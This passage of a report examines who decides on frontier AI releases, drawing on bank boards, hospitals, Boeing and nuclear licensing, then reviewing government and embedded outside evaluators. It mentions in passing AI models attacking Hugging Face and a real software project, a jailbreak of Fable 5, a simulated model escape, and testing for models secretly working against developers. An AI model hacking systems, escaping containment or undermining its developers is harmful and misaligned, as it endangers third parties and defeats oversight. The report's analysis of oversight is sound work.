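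The people in a field also affect which subjects it studies. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) that the variety of topics in AI had stopped growing. Researchers at companies covered a narrower range than academics. They concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on AI's social and ethical effects. Most new doctoral graduates in AI now go to companies, so the topics company researchers choose affect the field more than they used to.

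*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) also found that AI research narrowed after about 2012. The study sorted 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and measured how unequally researchers divided their attention with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every topic gets the same share and close to 1 if a single topic gets nearly everything. Inequality had been falling, but it began to rise at about the time deep learning took off. The rush into language models since ChatGPT appeared has probably narrowed the field further, but the study can't confirm that because its data end earlier.

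Zhou and colleagues also show how a country's existing skills influence its later research. They treated two topics as related if the same people tended to publish on both. Countries were more likely to become strong in a topic if they were already strong in related ones. Japan specialised in robotics, for example, while China was strong in computer vision by the 2000s. Papers that fitted a country's existing strengths were more likely to become highly cited, which gives researchers a reason to stay close to their colleagues' work.

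If the same applies to companies, a laboratory full of people who know how to make models larger will tend to look for solutions that involve larger models. It may also treat safety as a problem of training and testing, because those are the skills its staff have, and pay less attention to how customers use the product or what happens when a safeguard fails.

A narrower field can make developers more likely to share the same errors. If several developers train their models in much the same way and watch for bad behaviour by reading the models' written reasoning, a weakness in that approach could affect all of them. An attack that works on one company's model may work on another's. But when models are similar, a safeguard that one company develops is also more likely to work for its rivals. If companies built entirely different kinds of AI, each kind would need its own safety research, and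 safety researchers are already scarce.

### Do different people build safer systems?

Of this research, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) came closest to testing whether the people who build a system affect how well it behaves. The researchers had about 400 AI engineers write programs that predicted people's performance in mathematics, and analysed 8.2 million of the predictions. They randomly varied the engineers' training data, their incentives, their knowledge of AI ethics and whether they received a reminder about bias.

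Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers who received it working harder and responding more to incentives. The researchers found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy.

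The formula for correlated errors predicts this pattern. No group had to be better than another for the combination to help. The result suggests that a company worried about bias should first improve its data, since better data made a larger difference than who wrote the program. But the engineers worked on separate programs, and a company gets the benefit only if it combines such work. Predicting mathematics scores is also very different from preventing a model from attacking someone else's computers.

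These studies don't compare the safety records of frontier developers with different kinds of staff. Such a comparison would be difficult because there are only a few companies and serious incidents are rare. Suppose one company had five incidents in a year and another had two. Even if both were equally dangerous, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 45 per cent of the time.

The company with more reported incidents might also be the more careful one, because a large, skilled safety team finds problems that a small one would miss, and candid managers publish what others would hide. Comparisons can also mislead when they ignore the order of events. Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, after the company's models had attacked Hugging Face. A simple comparison at the end of that year would have linked more alignment expertise on the board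 with a worse safety record.

Even a reliable difference between companies could have other causes, such as money. A rich company can afford both famous alignment researchers and the computing it needs to monitor its models. If its models turned out safer, the reason might be the monitoring rather than the researchers.

Competition can change how a company behaves while the same people remain in charge. When Anthropic loosened its safety framework in February 2026, all seven founders were still at the company.

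Regulation affects both safety and the evidence about it. Under California's reporting rules, the number of known incidents could rise even if models became safer. A legal duty could also lead a company to hire more safety staff and improve its safeguards at the same time, which would make the new staff look more effective than they were.

An experiment could avoid most of these problems. A developer could plant several mistakes in an old safety report, such as a claim of 300 independent tests that really came from 12 templates, and give the report to many small panels. Some panels would have only machine learning researchers, while others would include a statistician, a security tester or someone who had approved new medicines. The developer would assign people at random within each profession and count the mistakes each panel found and the false alarms it raised.

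This would cost very little compared with training a model, and it would show which mixture of people was best at spotting flaws, but not whether the chief executive would listen to them.

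## What do other hazardous industries show about putting experts in charge?

The frontier AI industry is too young to show whether companies are safer with experts in charge, but older industries provide some evidence. Researchers can compare hundreds of banks and hospitals, and after two Boeing airliners crashed, congressional investigators spent 18 months working out who had known what.

### Finance experts on bank boards

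After the 2008 financial crisis, many reformers blamed bank directors who didn't understand finance. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, checked whether banks with more financial experts on their boards had done any better. They studied between 193 and 322 American commercial banks, savings institutions and investment banks in each year from 2003 to 2008, all with more than $1 billion in assets.

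The researchers counted experts only among independent directors, those from outside the bank's management. A director counted as an expert if she worked, or had worked, at a financial firm, in a finance job at a non-financial company, as a professor of business or economics, or as a professional investor. The average share of experts rose from 22 to 27 per cent over the period, and about a quarter of the firms had none.

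Firms with more experts did worse in the crisis. Shares in the sample lost about 40 per cent on average in 2007 and 2008, and firms whose share of experts was one standard deviation higher lost about a further 5 per cent. This link disappeared across the whole sample once the researchers allowed for how each firm financed itself and how much it had lent against property, but it remained among the larger half of the firms.

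The experts' banks had also taken more risk beforehand. Their share prices fluctuated more, and the large ones held less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. In 2006 this seemed to help, because their shares did slightly better than other banks'. Banks with a larger proportion of independent directors on their boards, whatever those directors' background, tended to take less risk.

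Why would people who understand risk take more of it? Suppose a bank has $5 from its shareholders and $95 from depositors, whose money the government insures. It can make safe loans or risky ones. Ignoring interest on the deposits, the results after a year might be:

| | Safe loans | Risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| What the loans are worth | $103 | $120 or $80, equally likely |
| Average worth | $103 | $100 |
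| Average left for shareholders | $8 | $12.50 |
| Average cost to the government | $0 | $7.50 |

The risky loans are worse overall but better for the shareholders, who get $25 if the loans go well. If they go badly, the shareholders lose only their $5, and the government pays the remaining $15 that the bank owes its depositors. A director who fully understands the deal and takes her duty to shareholders seriously has a reason to vote for it, while one who doesn't understand it may turn it down out of caution.

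Minton and colleagues offer this as one explanation. In a 2011 summary of their work, they suggest another, that experts are simply more comfortable with complicated financial products. They leave the choice between the two explanations to later research.

Shareholders' interests may not fully explain the link between financial expertise on bank boards and risk-taking. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) examined 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany, which belong to their members and have no share price to push up. Greater financial expertise on the supervisory board still went with more risk, and performance was no better. The researchers suspect that entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

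In contrast, Fernandes and Fich (2009) found that among 398 American banks, those whose outside directors had more financial experience earned better returns in the crisis, failed less often and needed less bailout money. They measured expertise by years of banking experience, whereas the first study also counted accountants and business professors as experts, and only about 12 per cent of its experts were commercial bankers. So it's possible that knowing banking helps but knowing finance in general doesn't, although the two studies also used different banks and controls.

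These studies can't prove that the directors caused the results, because a bank that already wanted to take risks may have looked for directors who understood them. The published version of the first study (2014) still says that expert directors supported more risk before the crisis, and it reports no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to rubber-stamp their plans. At the very least, the reformers were wrong to assume that more financial expertise would reliably make banks safer.

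Frontier developers have a similar incentive. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, but an AI catastrophe could do far greater damage to other people. The director who best understands a model may also best understand how much the company would gain by releasing it. OpenAI's rule that its directors must ignore shareholder returns on safety questions is meant to remove that incentive, whereas the bank directors' legal duties tended to reinforce it.

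The comparison with banks has limits. The government insures bank depositors but not AI companies' customers. The bank studies measured harm mostly through losses to the banks and their shareholders, so the same measures wouldn't capture injuries to other people from a product that raised profits. A director who believes that AI might kill everyone also has a personal reason for caution that bankers didn't have in 2006.

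### Doctors in charge of hospitals

The evidence from hospitals is more encouraging. In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, Goodall (2011) looked up who ran the 100 American hospitals that scored highest in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care) in a 2009 magazine ranking. Doctors held 122 of the 300 chief executive posts, though some hospitals appeared on more than one list. Nationally, doctors ran only 235 of about 6,500 hospitals.

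Within the lists, hospitals run by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher than the others on a 100-point scale, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Doctors led 33 of the top 50 cancer hospitals and 18 of the next 50. The pattern held when Goodall left out hospitals that appeared on more than one specialty's list, so a few famous hospitals alone don't explain it.

This cross-sectional study covered only one year, and Goodall does not claim that doctors make better leaders. The best hospitals may prefer to hire doctors, or doctors may prefer to work there. She had no data on how long each chief executive had been in the job, so a doctor who arrived in 2009 could get the credit for a predecessor's work. Whether the chief executive was a doctor explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in cancer scores.

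The ranking may favour hospitals run by doctors. Part of each score came from a survey asking specialists which hospitals had the best reputation, and they may think more highly of places that other doctors run. Death rates within 30 days of admission, adjusted for how ill the patients were, also counted towards the score and are less open to this bias, but Goodall didn't report them separately.

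Later work suggests that hospitals need people who understand business as well as medicine. *Healthy Business?* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2020) compared hospitals in nine countries. Those close to universities that taught both subjects had better management and fewer deaths from heart attacks than those near universities that taught only one. This is again a correlation, and cities with such universities may differ in other ways.

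Goodall's favoured explanation is that expert leaders understand their organisation's core business intuitively, and that their staff trust them because they have done the same work. Both points could apply to Dario Amodei at Anthropic, who trained AI models before he managed others doing so.

However, a doctor's main job is making patients well, which is also what the public wants from a hospital. Most machine learning researchers have spent their careers making models more capable, but the public also wants the models not to hurt anyone. Someone who has spent years testing and securing models may be a closer equivalent to the doctor. Doctors can also lose their licence if they neglect their professional duty to patients, while machine learning researchers don't need a licence. And because a hospital treats thousands of people a year and soon learns which of them died, its doctors get regular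 feedback, which nobody gets on AI catastrophes.

### What Boeing's engineers knew

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

Boeing's 737 MAX crashes suggest that technical knowledge at the top of a company is not enough to prevent a disaster. Few companies have ever employed more aircraft engineers than Boeing, and Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive when the MAX entered service and when the crashes happened, had trained as an aerospace engineer.

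The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it, so it isn't neutral, but Indonesia's accident investigators had already criticised the reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about pilots. The committee said the crashes did not result from "a singular failure, technical mistake or mismanaged event" (quoted in Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

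The engineers lacked some knowledge, or at least didn't apply it. They assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within about four seconds, although most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. Predicting how quickly a startled person will work out what is wrong takes as much psychology as engineering, so a board full of aerodynamics experts might have made the same mistake.

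Boeing also had information that it didn't use. One of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated failure and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the aircraft. In 2015, an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS. According to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the committee's findings, Boeing dismissed or inadequately addressed its own staff's safety concerns about MCAS.

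In other cases, people with more authority overruled the experts. The FAA let selected Boeing employees check parts of the 737 MAX's design on its behalf, and some of them failed to pass on what they knew. Career FAA officials described managers overruling the agency's own specialists at Boeing's request. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five main factors from the committee's report, starting with "production pressures" and including "culture of concealment."

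So some engineering knowledge was missing, but people at Boeing had access to most of the important facts before the first crash. Another engineer on the board would have helped only if someone had shown her the simulator result or she had known to ask for it. A frontier AI developer could fail the same way if a tester's doubts were dropped from a report before it reached the chief executive.

AI differs from aviation in ways that make this failure both easier and harder to repeat. Boeing needed approval from a regulator, however weak, before it could sell any aircraft, while an AI company can usually release a model without official approval. But an AI company can withdraw a model from its own servers in minutes, while a fleet of airliners takes years to build and deliver. Crash investigators had flight recorders and a fairly clear chain of causes, whereas even the people who trained a neural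 network may not be able to explain why it misbehaves.

### How a reactor operator gets a licence

In some industries, a regulator rather than the employer decides who is competent. In the US, nobody may work the controls of a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency. The NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators* sets out the procedure.

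The employer first trains the applicant and certifies that she has enough experience, and a doctor checks that she is fit for the job. She then takes a written exam of 75 multiple-choice questions and must get at least 60 right. Next she takes an operating test, in which examiners walk her through the plant and watch her handle events on a simulator of its control room. An applicant to supervise other operators answers 25 more questions and takes a harder operating test. She must score at least 80 per cent on all 100 questions and at least 70 per cent on the extra 25.

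The power company may write the exam, but the NRC must approve it. The most realistic part is the simulator test. According to the NRC (1998), its own examiners run and grade this test, which covers both normal and abnormal conditions.

Applicants who fail the licensing test can't operate the reactor. Under the NRC's *§ 55.35 Re-applications*, they may apply again after two months, with a statement from their employer about their extra training. After a second failure, they have to wait six months. Those who pass get a six-year licence that covers only the plant where they applied, and they lose it if they leave the company. They must also keep in practice and go through regular retraining and retesting.

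Roughly 90 per cent of new reactor operators have passed the licensing exam in recent years, according to the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, and almost everyone passes the operating test. Employers have little reason to put forward people who aren't ready, so a high pass rate doesn't mean the exam is easy. It also doesn't show that licensing prevents accidents. Researchers have no unlicensed group to compare, because every commercial reactor in the country has licensed operators.

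A test also covers only the accidents its writers have thought of. The operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 all had licences, but they misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water because their training hadn't prepared them for the fault they faced.

For AI, the most important feature of this system may be that the law requires licences for the people in the control room, but not for the power company's chief executive or directors. The company can't run the reactor without licensed operators. This gives even a fairly junior operator some power, since her managers can't replace her with someone unlicensed if she objects to an order. Safety testers at a frontier AI developer don't have this protection.

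Reactor operators, however, have a much better-defined job than the people who control AI development. Engineers understand the physics of a reactor well enough to build an accurate simulator, and an operator can work at the same plant for decades. Nobody can build a simulator that shows what the next frontier model will do, because the best way to find out is to train it.

### Fit and proper to run a bank

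Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime does cover the people who run financial firms. It began with banks in 2016, in response to the financial crisis, and later spread to most regulated financial firms. Before someone becomes chief executive of a bank, for instance, the bank must ask the regulators to approve them as "fit and proper". The regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England.

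The regulators consider whether the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, using the firm's own assessment, references from past employers and a check for criminal convictions. They can also interview the candidate, but there is no exam. If they refuse, the person can't have the job. Each senior manager also has a written statement of what they are responsible for. If something goes wrong in that area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulators can fine them or ban them from the industry.

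Firms themselves check the employees below the senior managers. Every year they have to certify that each employee whose job could seriously harm the firm or its customers is still fit to do it.

The UK government now wants to loosen these rules. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that large firms complain of thousands of individual assessments a year, and that several respondents say the certificate has become a formality. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA expects to help save firms £229.9 million a year. For some senior posts, a firm would only have to notify the regulators of its choice instead of waiting for approval.

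The FCA admits it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent trouble. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports similar warnings from lawyers. In the government's consultation, a minority of respondents worried that firms would appoint unsuitable people under pressure from their headquarters. According to the law firm HFW (2026), since April 2026 a stand-in can do a senior manager's job until the regulators decide on the application, as long as the firm applies within 12 weeks.

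The complaints are mostly about cost and come largely from the firms that have to pay it, so they don't show that fitness checks fail. They do suggest that when an employer has to check thousands of its own staff every year, the checks tend to become a paperwork exercise.

Frontier AI would avoid much of that burden, since probably only a small number of people decide on releases at the leading developers. It would be harder for the examiners to know what to look for. Financial regulators have seen decades of bank failures and frauds and can recognise a candidate who was close to one, but AI examiners would have hardly any past disasters to ask about.

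### What an AI decision-maker might have to prove

California's 2025 law sets no qualifications for the people who apply a developer's safety framework. A government that wanted to add some could start with whoever signs the release decision. At Anthropic, that would be the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The requirements could also cover members of any committee that can stop a release.

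The people who control AI development need to judge evidence and act on it, not train models. Their ability to judge and act on evidence could be tested by combining the methods used in the nuclear and financial industries.

| What to examine | How | Who could set or run it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading safety evidence | A test report with planted mistakes, which the candidate has to find | Outside statisticians and model testers |
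| Knowing the company's own rules | Written questions on its safety framework and legal duties | The company writes them and a public body approves them |
| Handling an incident | A simulated emergency that lasts several hours | A public body runs and grades it |
| Record and interests | A check of past conduct and financial stakes | A public body |

In the simulated emergency, the candidate might learn that a model had escaped from its test environment. Many of the facts would be missing, and some of the others would be wrong. She would have to decide what to shut down and whom to alert, and work out how soon the law required her to report the escape.

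One objection to an exam is that AI has no agreed body of knowledge to test. In Field's survey, researchers disagreed about whether people could always switch off an AI system that behaved badly. An exam that marked one answer correct would test which side a candidate took. But nobody disputes how to calculate the failure rate that 300 clean tests can rule out, or that a test on last month's version may be a poor guide to this month's. An exam limited to such matters would leave out the most important question, how dangerous the next generation of models will be, so somebody could get full marks and still be wrong about it.

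The established companies might also shape the exam to favour themselves. Most people who know enough to write the questions work for a frontier developer or used to, and they could easily come to think that only people with their background are competent. A rule that demanded experience of training frontier models would keep out a new rival's staff, as well as the drug executive and the astrophysicist who now help to oversee Anthropic. The developers' planned Standards Authority would have the expertise to set the exam, but also the strongest interest in making it easy for its members and hard for everyone else. The nuclear system limits this danger by letting the company supply the details of its own plant while a public examiner grades the simulator test. That works only if the public body can hire good examiners, who would also need to wait before taking jobs at companies they had examined.

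Rapid change is a more serious problem. A six-year licence issued at the end of 2020 would have predated ChatGPT by almost two years and would only now be expiring. Even the nuclear regulator, the NRC, has trouble keeping up. It examines a new reactor's operators before the plant is running, sometimes without a finished control room to walk through or a simulator that matches it. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists the rules on operators' licences among those it is revising. In July 2026, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency's regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies".

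An AI licence could follow the nuclear practice of covering one plant at a time. It might lapse whenever the company reached a new level of dangerous ability under its own framework, as OpenAI did with Astra in September 2026. The signatory would have to show that she understood the new danger before approving the release. Examining a few dozen people seems manageable, though companies would complain about the delay and might be tempted to rate their models as less dangerous to avoid it.

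The bank studies suggest that no exam could stop a director who passed easily from using her skill to find the most profitable risk, as the finance experts may have done. Only the check on financial stakes addresses this, and it would be awkward to apply strictly because almost every chief executive in the industry would fail it.

A British bank whose chief executive failed to qualify would have to find another, but Mark Zuckerberg would still control Meta if he failed. The qualified person who signed releases in his place would know that he could have her dismissed. For a licence to mean much at such a company, the law would also have to protect its holder from dismissal for refusing to sign.

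## Can governments and outside evaluators check the companies' judgement?

To check a company's decision to release a model, an outside body needs people who can tell a good safety test from a bad one, access to the company's evidence, and the power to delay the release. Most bodies that might do this lack at least one of the three. In the table, staff numbers are from 2025 and sums of money are from 2026.

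| Body | People and money | What it may see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed) | $10 million a year | Models that companies choose to share | Nothing on its own authority |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; about $80 million a year | Models that companies choose to share | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, only some of whom work on frontier AI | Documents and models that it can demand by law | The supply of a model in the EU |
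| US Congress | 535 members, few with training in computing | Whatever it can subpoena | Any release, if it passes a law |
| Outside evaluators | METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months | Whatever each company agrees to | Nothing |

### What the public testers know

The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The best frontier researchers can earn $5 million a year, so the centre's whole budget would pay for two of them. METR, a non-profit, raised seven times the centre's annual budget in half a year, though donors may spread that money over several years.

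The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. Chris Fall, a neuroscientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, then took over and resigned after three months. The acting head is Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer who also runs the centre's parent institute (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He was still doing both jobs in November.

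By August, the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and attention. Without the reports, outsiders can't tell which is happening.

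The UK AI Security Institute is much better equipped to check the companies' judgement. In 2025, its chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving, who had done safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In December 2026, the institute reported that two of OpenAI's newest models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). A setup error had given the models some extra access at the start, but the institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both as "Critical" for hacking. Because the institute had built its own test, it could probably have found out if OpenAI had rated the models too low.

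Good testers also make mistakes. In July, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access and run the test without the usual safeguards against hacking. It said that no harm resulted, and it published an investigation in October. The institute also depends on companies to share their models, and it can't stop a release however bad the test results are.

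The EU AI Office has much more legal power. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model.

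However, the office's staff may be stretched. In 2025, only one of its units specialised in AI safety, while others promoted AI in business or handled different parts of the law. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, was an economist and career official. A recall also applies only in Europe, and a company that expected trouble there could release its model elsewhere first.

Unlike the British institute, Congress could ban a model or close a company, but few of its members could understand a test report. One exception is Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, who was preparing an AI bill in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Congress once had its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, which employed more than 140 people when Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Members now rely more on their own small staffs,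 other public bodies and the companies' lobbyists.

Uncompetitive pay makes all of this harder. Most American civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, and in 2025 the British institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. A frontier developer can pay several times as much for the same skills. Irving's move from industry suggests that some very good people will accept less money for work they consider important, but they are less likely to if they expect to lose their director every few months.

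### Who took Fable 5 offline?

In June 2026, the US government got two models withdrawn without any law on AI safety. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but came with safeguards meant to stop the public from using it for hacking. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the release several times and that officials hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

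Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned that his researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get round the model's safeguards. The officials sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

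On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then gave it 90 minutes to do so. Just after 5 p.m., a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The requirement covered some of Anthropic's employees, and the company had no way to check its users' nationality. By 10 p.m., it had taken both models offline for everyone.

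Lutnick therefore made the formal decision. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Lutnick's department sent the letter. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said Lutnick was acting at President Trump's direction. The evidence for Trump's role is weaker because it comes from one unnamed person, but a cabinet member is very unlikely to have taken such a step against the president's wishes.

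The main technical advice came from Amazon's report. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* cites a White House official who said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, had looked at Amazon's findings, and that officials felt they had "proof". Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the order, which makes its warning more credible. The NSA was a less neutral judge, since it had been pushing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan.

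The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. The White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over this kind of access. Relations were already bad because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, denied any connection with that dispute and said the government had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to cooperate.

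Outside experts doubted that the jailbreak was serious. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company. She said the researchers had found software flaws by asking the kind of questions that people defending computer systems normally ask, which was an intended use of the model. Anthropic argued that the same method worked on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A group of security experts later made a similar point in an open letter. An administration official replied that only Mythos was capable enough to be a threat.

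Good testers could have narrowed this technical disagreement by trying the same prompts on several models and comparing how much help each gave an attacker. A US official says the government ran its own tests, but it hasn't published them.

Lutnick and Bessent both made their careers in finance. Good advice could have made up for that, but press reports suggest that officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can build such safeguards yet. If the reports and these experts are right, the government asked for something impossible, and a competent adviser would have quickly told it so.

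Technical staff had more influence once the models were offline. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where Tom Brown, one of its founders, went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. The company thought it had already solved the problem, but the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI centre disagreed and got it to make further changes. The heads of several agencies then gave their approval, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, almost three weeks after the order. According to Axios, the centre helped decide when the models came back but had no part in the decision to remove them.

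Charlie Bullock, a legal scholar, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written the export laws for software that people use over the internet. Anthropic never tested this in court. It agreed to give the government its future frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Meanwhile, OpenAI was holding back its next model and talking to officials every day. One person told Axios that the order had created "a de-facto licensing regime".

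Even people who want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model have reason to dislike this precedent. Anthropic says the government should have that power, but under a law that sets out a fair process and relies on technical facts. In June, the company got 90 minutes' notice and, by its own account, no details of the threat. If the government had been wrong, nobody would have had a clear way to show it.

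### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to see a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during development, so a perfect test of the finished product could not have prevented the attack. Some risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of the model that employees use.

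The old terms were also restrictive. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

In September, after the details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Altman promised the same. Leading companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR the access Amodei had promised. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with four narrower arrangements.

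| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The risks of Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can't veto them but can redact non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay |
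| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | Two reports, with limits on what employees have said |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
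| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers, using Goodfire's own tools | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR has more freedom at OpenAI than the table might suggest, because it can set its own priorities within that training run. Goodfire has the weakest claim to be a check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

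Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. But Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. So if OpenAI withholds something important, readers should at least find out that it did.

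Talking to staff is harder. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to do so, and that none can read employees' internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors have to tell OpenAI before having any serious conversation. Few employees are likely to volunteer bad news on those terms, especially after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had been dealing with METR.

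Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but the public may learn only that Apollo couldn't answer a question about monitoring.

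OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a fair test of whether OpenAI follows through.

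Redaction can make even very good access less useful. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster, a sensible aim for a company worried about a race. METR was allowed to disclose how much it had to leave out, and it did.

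Readers of that report have to rely on METR's judgement more than on its evidence. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. METR is more credible than Anthropic here because it doesn't profit when Anthropic launches a product. But other experts, who might interpret the redacted material differently, can't check it.

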